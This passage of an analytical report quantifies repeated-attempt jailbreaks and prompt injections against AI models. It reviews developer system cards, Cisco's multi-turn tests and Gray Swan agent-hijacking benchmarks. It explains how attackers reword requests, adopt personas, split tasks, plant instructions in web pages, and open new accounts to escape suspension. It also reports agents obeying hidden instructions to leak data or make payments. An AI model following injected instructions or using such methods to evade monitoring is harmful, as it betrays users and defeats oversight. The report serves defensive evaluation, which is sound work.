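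Suspending an account after repeated detections can lower it. Suppose each attempt succeeds undetected with probability s and triggers a detection with probability d. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed, which changes nothing, so those attempts drop out of the calculation. Among the remaining attempts, a share d/(s + d) are detections. The attacker fails if the first k of them are all detections, so with independent attempts

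P(success before the k-th detection) = 1 − (d/(s + d))^k

With s = 0.004, d = 0.5 and k = 3, this is about 2.4%, compared with 87% for 500 unchecked attempts. The account lasts about six attempts on average. The table shows how the result changes with d and k when s stays at 0.004.

| Chance of detection per attempt | Suspend after 1 | Suspend after 3 | Suspend after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
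| 10% | 3.8% | 11.1% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 28.6% | 63.6% | 96.5% |

When s is much smaller than d, the formula is close to ks/d. Cutting s tenfold then lowers the attacker's total chance of success about tenfold, from 2.4% to 0.24% in the example. When the operator also counts detections, the attacker can no longer compensate with more attempts, so defences that lower θ become much more valuable.

The combination could be strong with prompt evaluation. If an evaluator missed one in 500 attempts, regardless of whether they would have succeeded, s would fall from 0.004 to 0.000008 and d would be 0.998. The chance of success before the third detection would be about 1 in 40,000. This assumes that misses are independent and equally likely for every request, but the evaluators repeatedly missed a few requests, which suggests they are not.

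Suspension helps less against attacks that succeed often. If s = 0.05, the chance of success before the third detection is 25%. A gradient-optimised image that works 60% of the time will probably succeed before any suspension. These limits also do not protect a model whose weights are public, because the attacker can run it privately. Only defences built into the weights apply to such a model, and the attacker can try to remove them.

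An attacker who opens a new account after each suspension is allowed another k detections. In the example, about 84 accounts, making roughly 500 attempts in total, would restore the 87% chance of success. The operator therefore has to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person or make accounts harder to open.

**False alarms.** Even a low false-alarm rate adds up for heavy users. Anthropic's newer system has a refusal rate of 0.05% per request. At that rate, a user who sends 10,000 harmless requests has about an 88% chance of at least three false detections. If the operator counts only the last 100 requests, the chance of three in any one set of 100 falls to about 1 in 50,000, but a determined attacker can respond by spreading attempts out.

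These calculations treat false alarms as independent, but people who often ask about sensitive subjects are likely to trigger more of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than their other classifiers did. A chemist could therefore reach three detections much sooner than the average user. Human review before suspension would reduce wrongful suspensions, but it would also give a real attacker more time.

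## Evidence from developers' tests and deployed systems

The largest Best-of-N experiments date from 2024. For newer commercial models, much of the public evidence is in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a new model. Developers can test a model with its safeguards on or off, which outsiders usually cannot do. Some developers now report success rates over several attempts.

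The cards cover two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file. Another person's AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) then reads it during an ordinary task. The attacker uses an injection to redirect the agent rather than to get a forbidden answer, so an injection success rate can't be used as a jailbreak rate. However, the chance of success over repeated attempts is calculated the same way for both, and developers report attempt counts more fully for injections.

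### Jailbreak tests by developers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test that the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the pass rate is 1 − ASR@n. Automated attackers adjust their strategy during a conversation in response to the model's answers. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones used in Astra's training. The test left out the classifiers that protect the public service, which a real attacker would also have to get past.

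Another test in the card uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models. OpenAI warns that the prompts were designed to defeat its earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. The same may be true of a comparison that OpenAI published separately, in which Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The table includes these figures and two from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which are for openly malicious requests, not jailbreaks. A dash means that no attempt count was given.

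| Model | Published | Test | Attempts | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | – | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | – | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 61 malicious coding requests | 10 each | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 112 malicious tasks on a computer | – | 93.75% |

An average refusal rate doesn't show how many requests would work at least once for an attacker who can make several attempts. Anthropic ran each of the 61 coding requests ten times, so a refusal rate of 89% means about 67 failures to refuse in 610 runs. Those failures could come from seven requests that nearly always worked or be spread over all 61, so the share of requests that worked at least once in ten attempts could be between 11% and 100%.

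In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The two products are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. In tests, Mythos gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The absence of known critical jailbreaks in Fable may therefore be due more to its safeguards than to the model's own refusals.

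### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers think models need extra protection. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by rewording the request, adopting a persona, splitting the task into parts or escalating gradually. They tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add.

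The table shows success rates for nine of the models. The single-prompt rates for the Nova models are calculated from the conversation rates and the gaps stated in the report.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
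| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro was safer than Nova 2 Lite against single prompts, but in conversation, attacks on Nova 2 Lite had the lowest success rate of all 15 models and those on Gemini 3 Pro the second highest. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found that success rates in conversation were two to ten times the single-prompt rates, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), whereas Nova 2 Lite's rate was lower in conversation.

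These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Conley and Chang calculate their margins of error as if every attack were independent, although each conversation contains about five attacks. Counting only the roughly 97 conversations per model would widen the margin for GPT-5.4 to about 9 points, but its conversation rate would still be far above 2.7%.

The conversation itself may not cause the whole difference. With the same requests and the same judge, an attacker who can continue after a refusal should usually do at least as well as one who cannot. Yet attacks on the Nova models succeeded less often in conversations, by 26 to 35 points. Earlier refusals may have made these models more careful, but the two tests also seem to use different requests. For example, the single prompts include profanity and specialised advice, while the conversations include murder and bomb threats. The single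 prompts were also already adversarial, and some of their tricks may have worked unusually well on Nova.

The Cisco results are good evidence that one attempt can give the wrong ranking, but they come from adaptive attacks, whereas Best-of-N uses independent attempts. The success rates for conversations therefore cannot be converted into a value of θ or used to predict success after 1,000 altered images.

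The two versions of Grok are a cleaner comparison because only one setting changed. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the attack success rate in conversation, from 88.3% to 43.5%, but the rate was still high. Conley and Chang used success labels from Cisco's existing data and did not recheck them, so the size of any judge error is unknown.

### Instructions hidden in third-party content

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers to build a benchmark from one of these competitions. The benchmark's 28 scenarios involve coding, tools and computer screens, and an attack succeeds if the agent does something like leak private data or make an unauthorised payment. For its Opus 5 card, Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that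 worked across several models.

Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, and built its own browser test. The table combines these results with older figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The last column gives 1 − (1 − θ)^N, the success rate expected if every scenario had the same θ.

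| Model | Published | Test | Attempts (N) | Success, one attempt | Success within N | Predicted with equal θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | Gray Swan attacks | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Competition attacks | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026 | Competition attacks | 15 | – | 16.5% | – |
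| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Competition attacks | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 7.1% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Browser | 10 | 3.7% | 8.5% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Competition attacks, larger set | 15 | – | 8.5% | – |

More attempts raised the success rate in every test with both figures, but by less than the equal-θ formula predicts. This is expected when some scenarios are much harder than others. The comparison is only rough for Shade because its attempts are not independent random draws.

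The graphical interface test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of the successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The overall success rate of 0.54% therefore describes none of the scenarios well.

The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack is also noisy when successes are rare. In the coding test, Anthropic added probes, which inspect incoming content for hidden instructions. On Claude Mythos 5, the probes slightly lowered the share of successful attempts, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. This probably happened because a few rare successes fell in different scenarios, not because the probes made the model easier to attack.

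OpenAI's and Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan benchmark are not directly comparable. The attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol after 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's system card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round of the competition, so the set of attacks probably explains much of the difference. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include some. OpenAI's 8.5% rate for Astra is for a version with safeguards.

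The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% between Sol and Astra is more informative, because OpenAI tested both on the same attacks. The coding results for Claude are harder to interpret, because Shade learned its coding attacks on earlier models before Anthropic tried them on Opus 5. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of injection attempts in an internal test, up from 96.23%. If each attempt had the same chance of success in every scenario, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall from about 98% to 19%.

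Google and Meta publish less about injection testing. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found no injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models. For Meta, it listed only a test on AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks, with no results for repeated attempts. The 16.5% figure for Meta's Muse Spark comes from Anthropic, a competitor.

The benefit of extra safeguards has varied widely. On Opus 4.6, they lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In the browser test of the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic's strongest safeguards reduced the number of broken scenarios from 81 to 1 out of 129. These safeguards combine the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

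With the same safeguards, Opus 5 withstood all 1,290 attempts in the browser test. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate could still be as high as 0.23%. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge to hack an AI assistant, in which 6,000 attempts failed. He thinks developers' training has made injections much harder, but that these failures do not rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated method.

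### Images, screens and voice

The Astra card includes a test with disallowed requests that combine text and images. OpenAI reports that Astra generally gave safer answers than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test measures the share of safe answers, not whether repeated attempts with altered images eventually succeed, so it does not update the 2024 image results.

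Anthropic's browser test comes closer to an attack through images, because the agent sees some of the hidden instructions in screenshots. It sees others as page text, and the results do not separate the two. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the attacks. The test therefore measures how well the agent resists instructions it can read, not how small random differences in an image change its behaviour.

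None of the success rates above is for spoken input. For repeated attempts with altered recordings, the academic experiments remain the better evidence.

### Monitoring repeated attempts

Developers describe their monitoring only in general terms. OpenAI says that it combines model refusals with classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption, and that its safeguards have improved at using context from several conversations. That context matters for detecting Best-of-N attacks, because each attempt can start a new conversation and look like an isolated request.

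OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Unlike a suspended attacker, a flagged one can continue, but with a lower θ. In the earlier example, with θ = 0.004 and a 50% chance of detection per attempt, 500 attempts have an 87% chance of success without monitoring. That chance falls to about 20% if θ drops tenfold after the third detection, and to 2.4% if the third detection leads to suspension.

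OpenAI's descriptions do not give the chance of detection or the number of warnings before it acts, so outsiders cannot make this calculation for the real service. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely get as many attempts as its tests allow, because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, but it does not say by how much.

Monitoring individual accounts is less useful against prompt injection. As Anthropic points out, one instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If 1,000 people's agents read it and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, two will obey on average. The attacker gets 1,000 attempts without sending the model anything, and each user's account records only one attempt.

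### Evidence of real misuse

All these success rates come from tests, so they do not show whether anyone has misused a deployed service by combining repeated sampling with altered images or recordings. Conley and Chang caution that their rates are not estimates of how often attacks happen in practice.

Such misuse could easily stay out of public view. A successful attacker has little reason to report it, and a developer can count only the attacks it detects. Someone who gets a harmful answer on the fourth attempt leaves a record of three refusals, much like an ordinary user who rewords a question. An attack with θ = 0.004 typically takes about 170 attempts and is much easier to notice. Even a complete list of detected cases would therefore tend to miss attacks on the requests that a model refuses least reliably.
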